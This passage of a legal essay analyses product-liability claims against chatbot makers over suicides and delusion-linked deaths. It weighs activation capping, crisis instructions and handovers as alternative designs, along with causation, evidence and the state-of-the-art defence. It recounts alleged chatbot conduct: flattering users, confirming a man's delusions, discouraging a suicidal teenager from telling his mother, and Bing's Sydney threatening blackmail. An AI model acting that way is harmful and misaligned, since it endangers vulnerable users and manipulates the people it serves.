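It is much harder to prove that **steering works on this kind of model**. The published successes with capping come from three downloadable models: Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, which Lu and colleagues tested, and Qwen3.5-27B, which Meek and colleagues tested. OpenAI has not released the weights of GPT-4o, so outside experts cannot repeat the experiments on it. A maker can also point out that steering results do not always carry over from one model family to another.

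The plaintiff can reply that Gemma, Qwen and Llama arrange their characters in very similar ways, even though they come from three unrelated companies. That is a decent reason to expect an Assistant Axis in GPT-4o too, but it does not show that capping along the axis would work as well in GPT-4o or have equally mild side effects.

A better reply would be to run the test. Each side in a US lawsuit can demand relevant evidence from the other, and Ulmer and colleagues warn companies to expect broad demands for records of their design decisions, internal testing and risk assessments, even in cases they may win. If OpenAI has ever tried steering GPT-4o, those records could settle the point. If it has not, the plaintiff could ask the judge to let an expert, under a confidentiality order, extract the vectors and replay the victim's conversations. OpenAI would object that this exposes its trade secrets.

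If nobody tests whether steering would have worked on GPT-4o, the result depends on who has the burden of proof. In Texas, the plaintiff has it and loses for lack of evidence. In California, once the plaintiff has proved that the design caused the death, OpenAI has to justify the design. That would be hard if it had never tested steering, so the plaintiff could win.

The plaintiff must also choose a steering method that addresses the chatbot's particular fault. Capping along the Assistant Axis suits a chatbot that drifts during a conversation, but not one that flatters by default, and there is little evidence that steering reduces default flattery. A family therefore has a better steering claim if the transcript shows a sensible chatbot getting steadily worse than if it shows flattery from the first message.

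**Its cost is acceptable.** This is the plaintiff's easiest point, because capping adds only about 0.0004 percent to the computation needed to produce a token. Llama 3.3 70B represents a token by 8,192 numbers at each layer. Capping multiplies each of them by the matching number in the axis, sums the results and, if the total is too low, adds a multiple of the axis to the token's numbers. That takes about 33,000 operations per layer, or roughly half a million for the 16 layers that Lu and colleagues capped. Producing the token takes about 140 billion operations, two for each weight.

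The maker would answer that computing is the smallest part of the cost, because each new model needs its own axis and thresholds, and engineers would have to repeat the safety tests with steering switched on. But a company that releases a new model has to test it anyway. And in Osorio's case, the court let jurors decide whether a far more expensive safety device was worth its price.

**The chatbot would still be useful.** Capping did little damage to scores for maths, knowledge, following instructions and emotional intelligence in Lu and colleagues' tests, or to programming in Meek and colleagues' tests. But neither team measured whether people still liked talking to the model or whether it could write a convincing villain. Even a slight loss per user adds up across hundreds of millions of users. The plaintiff can reply that Texas rules out an alternative only if it *substantially* impairs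 the product.

The plaintiff can also argue that some of what users lose through steering should not count against it. If people enjoyed GPT-4o because it agreed with them, part of what steering removes is the defect. A jury could reasonably disregard any comfort Soelberg took in hearing that he was not crazy. But if a steered chatbot gave a widow a checklist when she wanted sympathy, her loss would be harder to dismiss.

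**It adds no equal danger.** Safety devices can cause accidents. Barker's experts said the loader should have had seat belts, and the defence experts answered that belts would have stopped an operator from leaving quickly in an emergency. Tobriner also cited a case about an exploding fuel tank, where the court had to consider whether moving the tank would have made other, more common collisions more dangerous.

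The first of two such worries about steering is that it may weaken a model's refusals. The plaintiff has a good answer, because Li and Kasneci largely corrected that problem in the vectors they tested, and capping towards the default character reduced harmful answers.

Making a chatbot less warm may also drive away a person who has nobody else to talk to, or leave that person feeling rejected. The experiments on steering used simulated users and scripted messages, so they offer almost no evidence on whether this happens. Under the Restatement, that gap hurts the plaintiff, who must show that the steered chatbot is safer overall to establish a reasonable alternative design.

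### A risk-utility example

Suppose, using invented figures, that a family proposes steering for a chatbot that does not have it. Steering would prevent six serious injuries a year, which the jury values at $10 million each, for a benefit of $60 million. The extra computing would cost $5 million. The benefit exceeds the cost by $55 million, so the maker would struggle to justify leaving steering out.

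The maker's experts then testify that steering makes the chatbot stiffer, which costs users $50 million a year in lost usefulness, and that its colder replies cause $20 million of new harm. These side effects raise the total cost of steering to $75 million. That is $15 million more than its benefit, so steering fails the cost-benefit test.

| Invented figures, in millions of dollars a year | Computing cost only | With lost usefulness | With new harm as well | Steering only in flagged conversations |
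|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injuries prevented | 60 | 60 | 60 | 40 |
| Computing | −5 | −5 | −5 | −6 |
| Lost usefulness | – | −50 | −50 | −5 |
| New harm from colder replies | – | – | −20 | −4 |
| Balance | +55 | +5 | −15 | +25 |

Lost usefulness alone does not defeat steering here, but the harm from colder replies does, and the real evidence is weakest for that figure. With the other figures fixed, steering passes only if that harm is below $5 million. A plaintiff in Texas who could not show that the harm was below $5 million would probably lose, as would a maker in California who could not show that it was above.

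In the last column, a probe turns steering on only when it detects danger. This version fails to prevent two of the six injuries, because no probe detects every danger, but most users never notice a change. A plaintiff would do better to propose this narrower design than steering for everyone, though the plaintiff would then need evidence that both the probe and the steering work.

The example compares the chatbot with steering to the same chatbot without it. The table leaves out ChatGPT's value for homework and programming because steering would preserve most of it. Guidance for judges from New Jersey Courts quotes a version of this approach, adopted in the Restatement's comment f, in which jurors decide whether leaving out a particular feature was right or wrong on balance. In California, jurors weigh the benefits of "the challenged design", a looser phrase that a maker might use to bring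 in all of its product's benefits. The plaintiff would answer that the five factors include the drawbacks of an alternative design, which only makes sense if jurors are comparing two designs.

Jurors do not have to fill in a table, and many would resist putting a price on a teenager's life. A small positive balance may not be enough either, since under the same New Jersey Courts guidance a design is not automatically defective because the proposed alternative is better on balance.

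### When the product is role-play

People use Character.AI to talk to characters other than a helpful assistant. A floor as high as the one Lu and colleagues used would make every Character behave more like a consultant. The company could argue that the plaintiff wants it to sell a different product rather than a safer version of its current one.

The makers of Barker's loader made a similar argument. Barker's main expert said that the machine needed outriggers, arms that extend to the ground and steady it. The defence replied that outriggers would have given it the abilities of a crane. The court sent the case back because of a faulty jury instruction, without deciding that point. But the trial evidence suggests how a plaintiff can answer the argument, because a competitor already offered outriggers as an option on a taller loader, so a machine could have them and still be a loader. The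 equivalent for a companion app would be a steered Character that users still recognise and enjoy.

There is a little evidence that this is possible, since a capped Qwen stayed in character as a shady information broker. A plaintiff could also propose something gentler than a return to the default character:

- Engineers could set the floor by the typical position of the app's own well-behaved Characters, so that a pirate could remain a pirate.
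- They could cap a different direction, such as one for encouraging dependence, and leave the Assistant Axis alone.
- The company could apply a strict cap only to accounts that belong to minors, if it can tell which those are.

All three are plausible, but a plaintiff would have to pay for the experiments to show that they work on a companion app.

New Jersey law offers a way to decide how much role-play a maker may protect. Under the statute quoted in New Jersey Courts, a maker has a defence if the harm came from an inherent characteristic of the product that its ordinary users would recognise as unsafe. The state's Supreme Court has held that a characteristic is inherent only if it is essential, not merely desirable, meaning that removing it would measurably reduce the product's fitness for its central purpose.

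Character.AI depends on playing characters, but not on insisting to a child that a Character is a real person, as Garcia alleged it did. It is less clear whether it depends on romance, because some adults use companion apps for that. The company would also have to show that its ordinary users recognised the danger. It had rated the app for ages 12 and up when Setzer began using it, and few 12-year-olds know that they could become dependent on a Character.

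A family might also argue that romantic or sexual role-play with children is manifestly unreasonable, in which case comment e would not require the family to prove an alternative. New Jersey has a similar but narrow exception to one of its defences. The judge must find, by clear and convincing evidence, that the product is egregiously unsafe, that it has little or no usefulness, and that either users cannot be expected to know the risk or the product endangers other people. An app with millions of contented adult users would not meet the condition of little or no usefulness unless the judge considered only its usefulness to children.

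### Simpler rival designs

Families may not need to propose steering as the alternative design. Zane Shamblin, who was 23, died by suicide in 2025 after what his parents describe as a four-hour conversation with ChatGPT. McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025) reports that their suit proposes that the chatbot should have refused to discuss self-harm or ended the conversation, that it should have escalated the crisis properly, and that OpenAI could have used safeguards already in use elsewhere. The parents also allege that ChatGPT displayed a message about handing their son over to a human but connected him to nobody and continued the conversation. A juror needs no evidence about activations to see that a working handover would have been a safer design.

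Simple alternative designs are also cheaper to prove. Pariente quotes the Kansas Supreme Court on a scholar's objection that the cost of producing an alternative design can make it economically impossible to sue in a small case. A steering claim needs a specialist, computing time and probably a long fight over access to the model. If the claim is instead that the chatbot should have ended the conversation, the family's lawyer mainly needs the transcript and a rival chatbot that does end such conversations.

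However, a simple design has to pass the same five steps. Ending the conversation is feasible and costs almost nothing, but it may fail the last step because guidance on suicide prevention favours staying engaged. OpenAI could argue that cutting off thousands of distressed people would cause more deaths than it prevented. A stronger proposal is a chatbot that stays in the conversation, follows instructions written with clinicians and brings in a real person. Goel and colleagues found few faults in replies written under such instructions. A company that only rents its model could also use these instructions.

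Cases about delusion are different because there may be no single moment when the chatbot should have stopped. The suits over Soelberg describe a chatbot that kept confirming his suspicions, and a rule about self-harm might not have applied to most of what he wrote. The main alternatives to steering here are a stricter system prompt, further training, and perhaps the short reminder of the chatbot's role that Ding and colleagues inserted into long sessions. In most published comparisons, prompting or training did at least as well as steering.

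OpenAI could use those comparisons to attack a steering claim, but they could also help the family, which needs only one feasible design that would have been safer. An expert who testifies that better training reduces flattery more than steering does is describing such a design. OpenAI's retrained model of October 2025 is an obvious candidate in cases about later injuries involving older versions, although many courts restrict the use of a maker's later improvements as proof that the earlier product was defective.

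A family need not choose a single alternative. Barker's experts listed outriggers, a roll bar, seat belts, an automatic lock on the levelling lever and a "park" position on the transmission. A family could plead a working handover and better training first, and add steering in case the maker shows it already had both.

If a maker already has simpler safeguards, the benefit of steering in the balance is limited to the injuries those safeguards miss. Suppose, in the invented example, that crisis instructions already prevent five of the six injuries. Steering would then prevent one more, avoiding $10 million in harm. That exceeds the $5 million computing cost, but the claim would fail if lost usefulness and new harm together exceeded the remaining $5 million. To win on steering against such a maker, a family would need strong evidence that the existing safeguards failed in long conversations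 and that steering would have kept working.

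## Proving that steering would have prevented the harm

Even a family that identifies a good alternative design has to prove that the lack of it led to the person's death. The family must show that steering would probably have changed what the chatbot wrote, and that the new replies would probably have changed what the person did. An expert can test the first claim in a laboratory, but not the second.

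California courts ask whether the defendant's conduct was a "substantial factor" in causing the harm, a test that *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) traces to the 1991 case *Mitchell v. Gonzales*. A substantial factor doesn't have to be the only cause, so a family doesn't need to show that the chatbot mattered more than depression or loneliness. But the claim usually fails if the same harm would have happened anyway.

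### Suicide as an intervening cause

US courts traditionally treated suicide as a superseding cause, a later, independent act that breaks the causal chain between the defendant's carelessness and the death. *Scott v. Amazon.com, Inc.*, decided by the Washington Supreme Court in February 2026, recounts a 1930 case in which Harvey Arsnow killed himself after a taxi badly injured him. His widow lost because she could not show that he had acted in delirium or on an uncontrollable impulse caused by his injuries. In 1971, a Washington appeals court limited the rule, holding that a hospital could be liable for a patient's suicide attempt if it already knew of the risk, because it had a duty to guard against that danger.

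The Amazon case concerned four people aged 17 to 27 who killed themselves with a toxic chemical bought on the site. Their families alleged that Amazon kept selling the chemical after bereaved parents told it about such deaths, and that it recommended other products that made suicide easier. The court held that suicide does not automatically break the chain of causation, and that a jury should decide whether Amazon could have foreseen it. The court was ruling on a motion to dismiss, so Amazon can still argue that the buyers misused the product. The decision doesn't bind California courts, and many states still follow the older rule that suicide breaks the chain of causation.

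The chatbot suits rely heavily on what the company knew. According to the Raines' *First Amended Complaint*, ChatGPT's memory feature had recorded that Adam was 16 and that he called the chatbot his "primary lifeline". As EPIC's *Washington Supreme Court Allows Suicide Kit Lawsuit Against Amazon to Proceed* explains, the privacy group made a similar argument against Amazon, that a company that collects extensive data on its users can better predict what they will do. The argument is stronger against a chatbot maker, since users often tell the chatbot outright what they plan to do.

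Four of the first eight California suits also allege a violation of the state's criminal law against deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide, according to the plaintiffs' petition in *Order Re: Petition for Coordination*. If a court accepts that claim, OpenAI would struggle to argue that a suicide was an unrelated later event, because the law exists to prevent suicide. But the families would have to show that somebody acted deliberately, which is difficult when software wrote the words.

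Soelberg's estate might succeed even under the old rule. The estate claims that ChatGPT fed the delusions that led to his death, and could argue that he was no longer in control of his actions. That argument is harder for Adam Raine's family because he planned his death over months. OpenAI says Adam misused ChatGPT. According to Claims Journal, the family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that Adam had used it "in the very way it was programmed to act".

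### Replaying the conversation

The experiment in which capping improved Llama's replies to a simulated user in distress is a useful model for a courtroom test, but it is not evidence about ChatGPT. A plaintiff's expert would have to run a similar test on GPT-4o with the victim's own conversations:

1. Restore the version of GPT-4o that wrote the replies, with the same system prompt and settings. The expert also needs whatever the memory feature had stored about the user by that date, because ChatGPT used those details in later conversations.
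2. Run the restored model without capping. If its replies do not resemble those in the log, the restoration has failed.
3. Compute the Assistant Axis and its thresholds from other conversations, and fix them before looking at the victim's. Otherwise the expert could adjust the cap until this one transcript came out well.
4. Choose which messages to test by a rule set in advance, such as every message that OpenAI's moderation software flagged.
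5. Generate a few hundred replies to each of those messages with capping, and a few hundred without.
6. Ask clinicians to grade the replies against written criteria, without telling them which ones came from the capped model.

The test must be repeated because a chatbot picks its words partly by chance. In one published capping experiment, an uncapped Qwen that replied repeatedly at the same point in the same conversation refused to help with a fake passport only half the time. A single good reply from a capped model would therefore be weak evidence that capping would have prevented the harm.

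Suppose, using invented figures, that 60 percent of the ordinary replies to a message are harmful, but only 15 percent of the capped ones. In the worst case for the family, capping fails only on occasions when the ordinary model would have failed too. It would still have prevented this share of the harmful replies:

(60 − 15) / 60 = 75 percent

The chance that capping would have prevented the harmful reply in the log is therefore at least 75 percent. If capping cuts the rate of harmful replies by more than half, it would probably have prevented any given harmful reply. The published reduction of nearly 60 percent is just above that threshold, but it was measured during deliberate attacks on the models rather than in conversations with people in distress.

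The expert would also have to show that drift was the problem. The Raines' complaint cites OpenAI figures in which GPT-4o scored 100 percent on a self-harm category with single prompts but 73.5 percent in multi-turn conversations. OpenAI has conceded that parts of a model's safety training may degrade in long exchanges. These facts support a claim about drift, although the multi-turn tests may also have been harder in other ways.

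The complaint also alleges that in May 2024 OpenAI instructed ChatGPT never to "change or quit the conversation" when users discussed suicide. If the chatbot kept talking because of that instruction, capping might have changed little, and deleting the instruction might have been enough. A careful expert would also test the model without the instruction.

### After the first changed reply

A replay becomes less reliable once the capped model gives a different answer, because the user's next message in the log responds to the original answer. The conversations in the published capping experiments still flowed reasonably well, but that doesn't show what a real person would have written in response to the capped model.

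The error in a replay could favour either side. The user wrote the logged messages in response to harmful replies, so they may keep pushing the capped model away from its default character and make capping look less effective than it would have been. But a user who disliked the cautious replies might have rephrased his requests as fiction or moved to another chatbot, and the replay would miss that.

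An expert could handle the problem in three ways:

| Type of replay | Method | What it tests | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reply at a time | Keep the real log up to a chosen message and generate only the next reply | Whether capping changes that reply | No evidence about later replies |
| Whole conversation with fixed messages | Replace every reply but keep the user's messages | Whether the capped model stays stable over many turns | The messages stop matching the replies |
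| Whole conversation with a simulated user | Have another language model play the victim | Ways the conversation might have gone | Nobody can check that the simulation resembles the victim |

Replaying one reply at a time gives the most reliable evidence, and it closely matches a design in which an alarm switches capping on partway through a conversation. If the alarm had gone off at the 500th message, everything before that message would be exactly as in the log. Those earlier messages would have been different if capping had been on from the start. The test therefore suits a plaintiff who proposes steering only flagged conversations better than one who proposes steering all of them.

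### Whether the person would have acted differently

Evidence about the person has to come from the transcript and from the rest of his life. In the strongest passage in the Raine complaint, Adam wrote that he wanted to leave a sign of his plan in his room so that someone would find it and try to stop him. ChatGPT urged him not to. A few minutes earlier, it had told him that it was "honestly wise" to avoid opening up to his mother about his pain for now.

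If the chatbot had encouraged Adam to tell his mother, and he had done so, an adult in the same house would have known of the danger. This argument helps the family because it is easier for a jury to believe than a claim that warmer or less flattering language would have cured his despair.

OpenAI can answer that ChatGPT told Adam more than 100 times to seek help, without success. According to the complaint, Adam also told ChatGPT that he had been suicidal since he was about 11. The family can reply that advice to seek help counts for less when the same chatbot discourages a boy from confiding in his mother.

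Families will probably also face arguments that something else caused the harm. Law360's *Social Media Cos., Teens Spar Over Evidence Ahead Of Trials* describes a dispute in California over whether jurors should hear about alleged domestic violence in the homes of teenagers who are suing social media companies. A chatbot maker could ask to present similar evidence.

Each step of a case can also look stronger than the case as a whole. Suppose there is a 75 percent chance that steering would have changed a crucial reply, and a 60 percent chance that the new reply would have prevented the death. The chance of both is 0.75 × 0.60, or 45 percent, which is less than the family needs. Few jurors would do this calculation themselves, but a defence expert might present it. The family could respond that steering would have affected hundreds of replies over several months, any one of which might have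 led Adam to tell someone. Both sides would have to guess the second probability, because none of the published steering experiments measured what people at risk did afterwards.

### Access to the logs and the model

A victim's family can often find the conversations on a phone or computer, as the Raines did. People harmed by someone else's use of a chatbot usually need a court order to get them. In April 2026, a woman sued OpenAI, claiming that GPT-4o had reinforced her former boyfriend's delusions about her and helped him harass her. Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) reports that a San Francisco judge gave OpenAI four days to hand his chat logs to her lawyers.

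Another dispute followed the February 2026 shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in which 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people. Victims, families and the provincial government sued OpenAI, which asked to keep the shooter's ChatGPT conversations sealed. Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley rejected that request on December 3 and ordered their release on December 8, except for those about weapons and explosives (The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026)). OpenAI had cited the Stored Communications Act, a U.S. federal law that restricts the disclosure of users' electronic messages, but Corley held that it had not shown the law applies to ChatGPT. The company is also challenging a provincial privacy regulator's demand for documents about the shooting (The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details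 of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026)).

The largest disclosures have come in copyright cases. News organisations first asked for 120 million ChatGPT logs, and OpenAI proposed 20 million, the National Law Review reports. OpenAI later resisted handing over even the 20 million. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025) explains that the judge thought removing users' identities and restricting access to the logs would protect their privacy. Schliep's *OpenAI Must Produce Chat Logs, Exec Diary In Copyright MDL* (2026) reports that in March 2026 a judge ordered OpenAI to produce tens of millions more. The law professor Matthew Sag "absolutely" expects similar requests in the suits over psychological harm (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert*). A large sample could show how often GPT-4o gave harmful replies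 to people in distress, and how many users a proposed alarm would flag by mistake.

Some logs may no longer exist. For part of 2025, a court order in the copyright litigation required OpenAI to preserve all of ChatGPT's output, even from private chats. Willison (2025) notes that the logs saved under the order remained accessible after it ended. A family whose relative deleted conversations after the order ended may have less evidence.

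None of these orders gave anyone a model. A log contains what the chatbot wrote, but a replay with capping needs the weights and software that can read and change the activations. No court in the chatbot suits appears to have ruled on a request for these. A judge could protect OpenAI's trade secrets by having the expert run the test on OpenAI's machines and take away only the replies, or by appointing a neutral expert. OpenAI must preserve relevant evidence once it expects a lawsuit, and this should include the weights of a model it has withdrawn from service.

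### The rules on expert evidence

Before jurors can hear about a replay, the judge has to find it reliable enough. The suits by Soelberg's estate and the Tumbler Ridge victims are in federal court, where judges follow *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, a 1993 Supreme Court decision. They consider whether the method can be tested, whether other scientists have reviewed it, how often it is wrong, what standards govern its use and how widely experts in the field accept it.

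The coordinated California cases come under *Sargon Enterprises v. University of Southern California* (2012), which requires judges to exclude speculative expert opinions. Sargon, a small maker of dental implants, claimed that it lost as much as $1 billion in profits because the university failed to complete a clinical study properly. Its expert reached the highest figures by comparing Sargon with the largest companies in the industry. The California Supreme Court held that the trial judge rightly excluded this testimony because the evidence did not support the comparison.

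In their petition, the plaintiffs call challenges under *Sargon* "virtually inevitable" and expect the first eight cases to require testimony from at least 15 experts. A simulated victim is an obvious target for such a challenge because, like the lost profits claimed in *Sargon*, the simulation would describe in detail something that never happened, with little evidence that it would have happened that way.

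Replaying one reply at a time stands a better chance, because OpenAI's own expert could repeat the test and both sides could measure its errors. Grading the replies is the least certain part. In the published capping experiments, an AI judge agreed with a human on 91.6 percent of 200 replies, but the clinicians OpenAI consulted about its own chatbot disagreed with one another far more often. A fall in harmful replies from 60 to 15 percent would probably be too large for that much disagreement to explain, but a fall from 20 to 15 percent might not be.

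If the judge applied California's separate rule for new scientific techniques, the replay method would also need general acceptance among scientists. Steering has a substantial literature, but using it to reconstruct what a chatbot would have told a particular person is new.

### The moderation flags in Raine

According to the Raines, OpenAI's moderation software flagged 377 messages in Adam's conversations for self-harm. It scored 181 of them above 50 percent and 23 above 90 percent. Flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025, but the system never stopped a conversation. The family contrasts this with ChatGPT's automatic refusals to reproduce copyrighted books.

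If these allegations are true, the family has a weak claim that OpenAI should have had better detection. A probe that raised the number of flags from 377 to 500 would have made no difference if OpenAI's systems did nothing with them. The family's stronger claim is that the flags should have triggered an automatic response, such as instructions written with clinicians, a handover to a human or steering.

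The one important exception is the night Adam died, when he uploaded a photograph of his preparations, which the family says the moderation software scored at 0 percent for self-harm. Better detection might have helped then, but so might a simple count of the earlier flags. The family alleges that OpenAI could already analyse patterns across whole conversations.

OpenAI could answer that the flags look clearer in hindsight. About half of them scored 50 percent or less, and a novelist writing about suicide could set off many flags without being in danger. Its logs could show how many users receive 20 flags a week. A strong response to each of these users would be practical if there are few of them, and a mild response, such as switching the model to crisis instructions, would be practical even if there are many.

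Other cases suggest that shutting down an account can fail too. In the stalking case, the woman alleges that OpenAI's automated system shut down the man's account in August 2025, but that a human reviewer restored it the next day. OpenAI banned Van Rootselaar's account in June 2025, but she opened another. An automatic change in the chatbot's replies would not depend on a reviewer, and it could take effect on a new account once the software detected the same danger. But it would not have alerted the police, and Altman apologised to Tumbler Ridge for OpenAI's failure to do so.

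The 23 messages that scored above 90 percent would be a good place to begin a replay in the Raine case. An expert could compare GPT-4o's ordinary replies to those messages with the replies it gives when steered and when given crisis instructions. If the instructions worked as well as steering, the family could prove that an automatic response would have changed the conversation without defending steering.

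## The state-of-the-art defence: what could be known and done at the time

A replay of Adam Raine's conversations with activation capping turned on would use a technique that nobody had published when he died in April 2025. OpenAI could raise the state-of-the-art defence, arguing that no company is at fault for leaving out something that did not yet exist. Some version of this defence must be right. The Wright brothers' first aircraft had no brakes, landing gear, radio or seats, as Ausness notes in *Fasten Your Seat Belt, Orville!*, but it would be absurd to call it badly designed for lacking a radio. Courts disagree about what "state of the art" means and how much it should count. With chatbots, they must also decide which date to judge the design by, because a maker can change a chatbot every week.

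### Custom, knowledge and feasibility

"State of the art" can refer to what the industry did, what scientists knew, or what a maker could practically have done. These can differ widely, as they do for activation steering. Researchers had published working methods by the end of 2023, but it is still unclear whether any maker steers a regular commercial chatbot. The date when a maker could practically have done so falls somewhere between publication and industry adoption, and the two sides would dispute that date.

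The Texas Supreme Court's *Boatland of Houston, Inc. v. Bailey* (1980) is a leading case on the distinction. In May 1973, Samuel Bailey's bass boat hit a partly submerged stump and threw him into the water. The propeller killed him, either as he fell or when the boat circled back with its motor still running.

Bailey's family said that the boat should have had a kill switch, which stops the motor if the driver goes overboard. Racing boats had used homemade versions for 30 years. An inventor named George Horton had begun work on a simple one in November 1972, four months before Boatland sold the boat, and later testified that it required no technical breakthrough. But Horton kept the idea to himself until he received a patent in 1974, and other witnesses said that nobody could buy a kill switch in 1973. The jury found that the boat was not defective.

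An appeals court ordered a new trial because it thought the evidence about availability showed only how careful Boatland had been, which does not matter in strict liability. The Supreme Court reversed. It distinguished custom from the state of the art, which it defined as the "technological environment" when the maker produced the boat, including scientific knowledge, economic feasibility and the practicalities of implementation. A plaintiff may show that others already used the safer design, or only that someone could have developed it. The defendant may reply that the design cost too much, made the product less useful, or was too new for anyone to have adopted it.

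The defendant in *Boatland of Houston, Inc. v. Bailey* was a retailer, and the dissent objected that a retailer's inability to buy a kill switch did not show whether the manufacturer could have fitted one. A company that rents the model behind its chatbot is in much the same position as the retailer. It can truthfully say that capping was unavailable to it, but on the dissent's reasoning this would not help the developer that runs the model.

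Comment d to section 2 of the American Law Institute's 1998 Restatement lists three competing definitions of "state of the art" that have caused confusion: industry custom, the safest technology in commercial use, and the cutting edge of science. Under the comment, the question is whether the maker could practically have adopted a reasonable alternative design at the time of sale. A maker whose product was the safest on the market has a strong position, but an expert can still persuade a jury that a better design was practical, even if no manufacturer had considered it for commercial use. A family could therefore propose capping as the alternative design even though no chatbot on the market had it.

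### How much the defence is worth

In Texas, the state of the art is evidence about whether a safer design was feasible. The Texas Supreme Court said in a footnote that it is not a defence in its own right and that jurors should not be asked about it separately. Other states give it more weight.

| Place | Effect of the state of the art in a design case |
|---|---|
| California, consumer expectations test | None |
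| California, risk-benefit test | Evidence on whether a safer design was feasible; the maker has the burden of proof |
| Texas | Evidence on whether a safer design was feasible; the plaintiff has the burden of proof |
| Florida | Jurors must consider it, but may still find a defect |
| Indiana | A maker that followed it gets a presumption that the product was not defective, which the plaintiff can rebut |
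| Arizona, Iowa and Nebraska | A full defence if the maker proves that it followed the state of the art |
| New Jersey | A full defence if no practical and technically feasible alternative existed, with a narrow exception for egregiously unsafe products |

Florida's *State-of-the-art defense for products liability* (section 768.1257, Florida Statutes, 2025) requires jurors only to consider scientific and technical knowledge "at the time of manufacture, not at the time of loss or injury". A jury in one of the Florida State University suits could weigh that knowledge and still find against OpenAI.

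The full defences do not always protect a maker that was only average. Nebraska's statute defines the state of the art as the best technology reasonably available at the time, so a company that lagged behind its rivals would have trouble using the defence. Arizona, Iowa and Nebraska are also among the states that sued OpenAI in October 2026. Those suits mainly allege deception, so a defence about product design probably does not apply to them, but it could defeat a family's own suit in any of the three states.

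A maker can also plead ignorance, either of the danger or of a remedy for it. Chatbot makers can hardly plead ignorance of the danger. Anthropic recalls that in 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot took on an alter ego called Sydney, which declared love for users and threatened blackmail. Microsoft partly blamed long sessions, and that February it limited conversations to five exchanges. From then on, every chatbot maker had reason to know that a chatbot's character could change during a conversation. The date when a good enough remedy became available is still in dispute.

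### Research milestones and harms

Steering developed quickly in 2023. In August, Turner and colleagues showed in *Activation Addition* that they could change a model's tone by adding the difference between its activations for two contrasting words, such as "Love" and "Hate". In October, Zou and colleagues applied related methods to traits such as honesty in *Representation Engineering*. Rimsky and colleagues followed in December with *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, in which they steered two Llama 2 chat models, with 7 and 13 billion weights, on seven behaviours, including sycophancy.

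In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (June 2025), Wang and colleagues at OpenAI used a sparse autoencoder to find features in GPT-4o's activations that corresponded to undesirable characters. Turning up a "toxic persona" feature made the model misbehave, and turning it down in versions that had learned bad behaviour made them behave better. They did not test flattery or conversations with people in distress, but OpenAI could not easily tell a jury that nobody knew whether steering would affect GPT-4o at all.

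| Date | Research and products | Harms |
|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | Microsoft limits the length of Bing conversations | |
| August to December 2023 | Early steering papers, including one on sycophancy | |
| February 2024 | | Sewell Setzer dies |
| May 2024 | OpenAI releases GPT-4o; Anthropic shows Golden Gate Claude to the public | |
| January 2025 | AxBench finds that prompting beats steering | |
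| April 2025 | OpenAI withdraws a GPT-4o update that flattered users too much | Adam Raine dies; Florida State University shooting |
| June 2025 | OpenAI's researchers publish steering results on GPT-4o | |
| August 2025 | Anthropic announces persona vectors | Stein-Erik Soelberg kills Suzanne Adams and himself |
| October 2025 | OpenAI puts its retrained model into service | |
| January 2026 | Lu and colleagues publish the Assistant Axis and capping; Google DeepMind describes its Gemini probes | |
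| February 2026 | | Tumbler Ridge shooting |
| April 2026 | | Mathias Habib dies |
| October 2026 | Meek and colleagues report capping results on a reasoning model | |

### What each side could argue

Garcia's case has settled, but the death of Sewell Setzer in February 2024 is still a useful test of how the defence applies to an early harm. A plaintiff could argue that three teams had already published steering methods, that the mathematics was simple, and that two leading language-model researchers had founded Character Technologies. Under *Boatland*, it is enough that someone could have developed the safer design.

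The company has the better argument. The paper on sycophancy was less than three months old and covered two fairly small models. No published vector targeted romantic attachment or a chatbot's insistence that it was human, the faults Garcia complained of. When Boatland sold Bailey's boat, Horton's kill switch was further along than this research, since it was a working idea for the very danger at issue, and the Bailey family still lost.

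However, that defence covers only steering. In 2024, neither age checks nor reminders that a Character is not a person required new science. Microsoft had introduced its limit on conversation length a year earlier, and the Texas Supreme Court considers actual use, by the defendant or anyone else, the strongest evidence that a design was feasible. A limit of five exchanges would have ruined a companion app, but Character Technologies could have adopted something milder.

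Adam Raine used ChatGPT from September 2024 until the day he died, April 11, 2025, according to Verfassungsblog's *Chatbots, Teens, and the Lure of AI Sirens* (2025). By then the early steering papers were more than a year old, and Anthropic had made a steered model available to the public. His family could also argue that OpenAI had far more money and expertise than the academic teams that had made steering work.

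OpenAI would point to those teams' findings. AxBench, the most thorough comparison available that spring, showed that simple steering did much worse than prompting. Persona vectors were nearly four months away, and capping was nine months away. A reasonable engineer reading the literature in April 2025 might have concluded that steering was an interesting research tool but a poor way to fix a product.

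The state-of-the-art defence is persuasive on steering, but OpenAI would still have to explain why it did not write a better prompt or act on its own moderation flags.

Soelberg's case, four months later, is harder for OpenAI. By August 2025, when Soelberg killed his mother, the company had withdrawn an update for being too flattering, and its researchers had published their steering results on GPT-4o. Anthropic announced persona vectors, including one for sycophancy, on the first of that month. That was far too late for anyone to build them into a product, but the announcement undermines any claim that reducing flattery was not yet scientifically possible.

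When Mathias Habib died in April 2026, capping had been public for about three months. His family could argue that the capping rule fits on one line, that Lu and colleagues had tested it on emotional conversations, and that Google DeepMind had shown probes could run in a major commercial product. A company that builds and releases new models within months would have trouble persuading jurors that it needed more time to try adjusting an existing one.

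OpenAI could reply by quoting *Boatland*, in which the court accepted that an invention may exist and still not be feasible "because of the time necessary for its application and implementation". Lu and colleagues had themselves called commercial use an open challenge, and Meek and colleagues did not report results on a reasoning model until October. Google used its probes to detect cyberattacks rather than suicide risk among teenagers.

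A jury could reasonably go either way on capping in April 2026, and OpenAI would probably win in a state that puts the burden of proof on the plaintiff. Its defence would sound weaker after a death in early 2027, when capping would be a year old and a second team would have made it work on a newer kind of model. Even then, the maker could argue that the state of the art included something better, such as instructions written with clinicians, provided it had used them.

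### Which date counts when the product keeps changing

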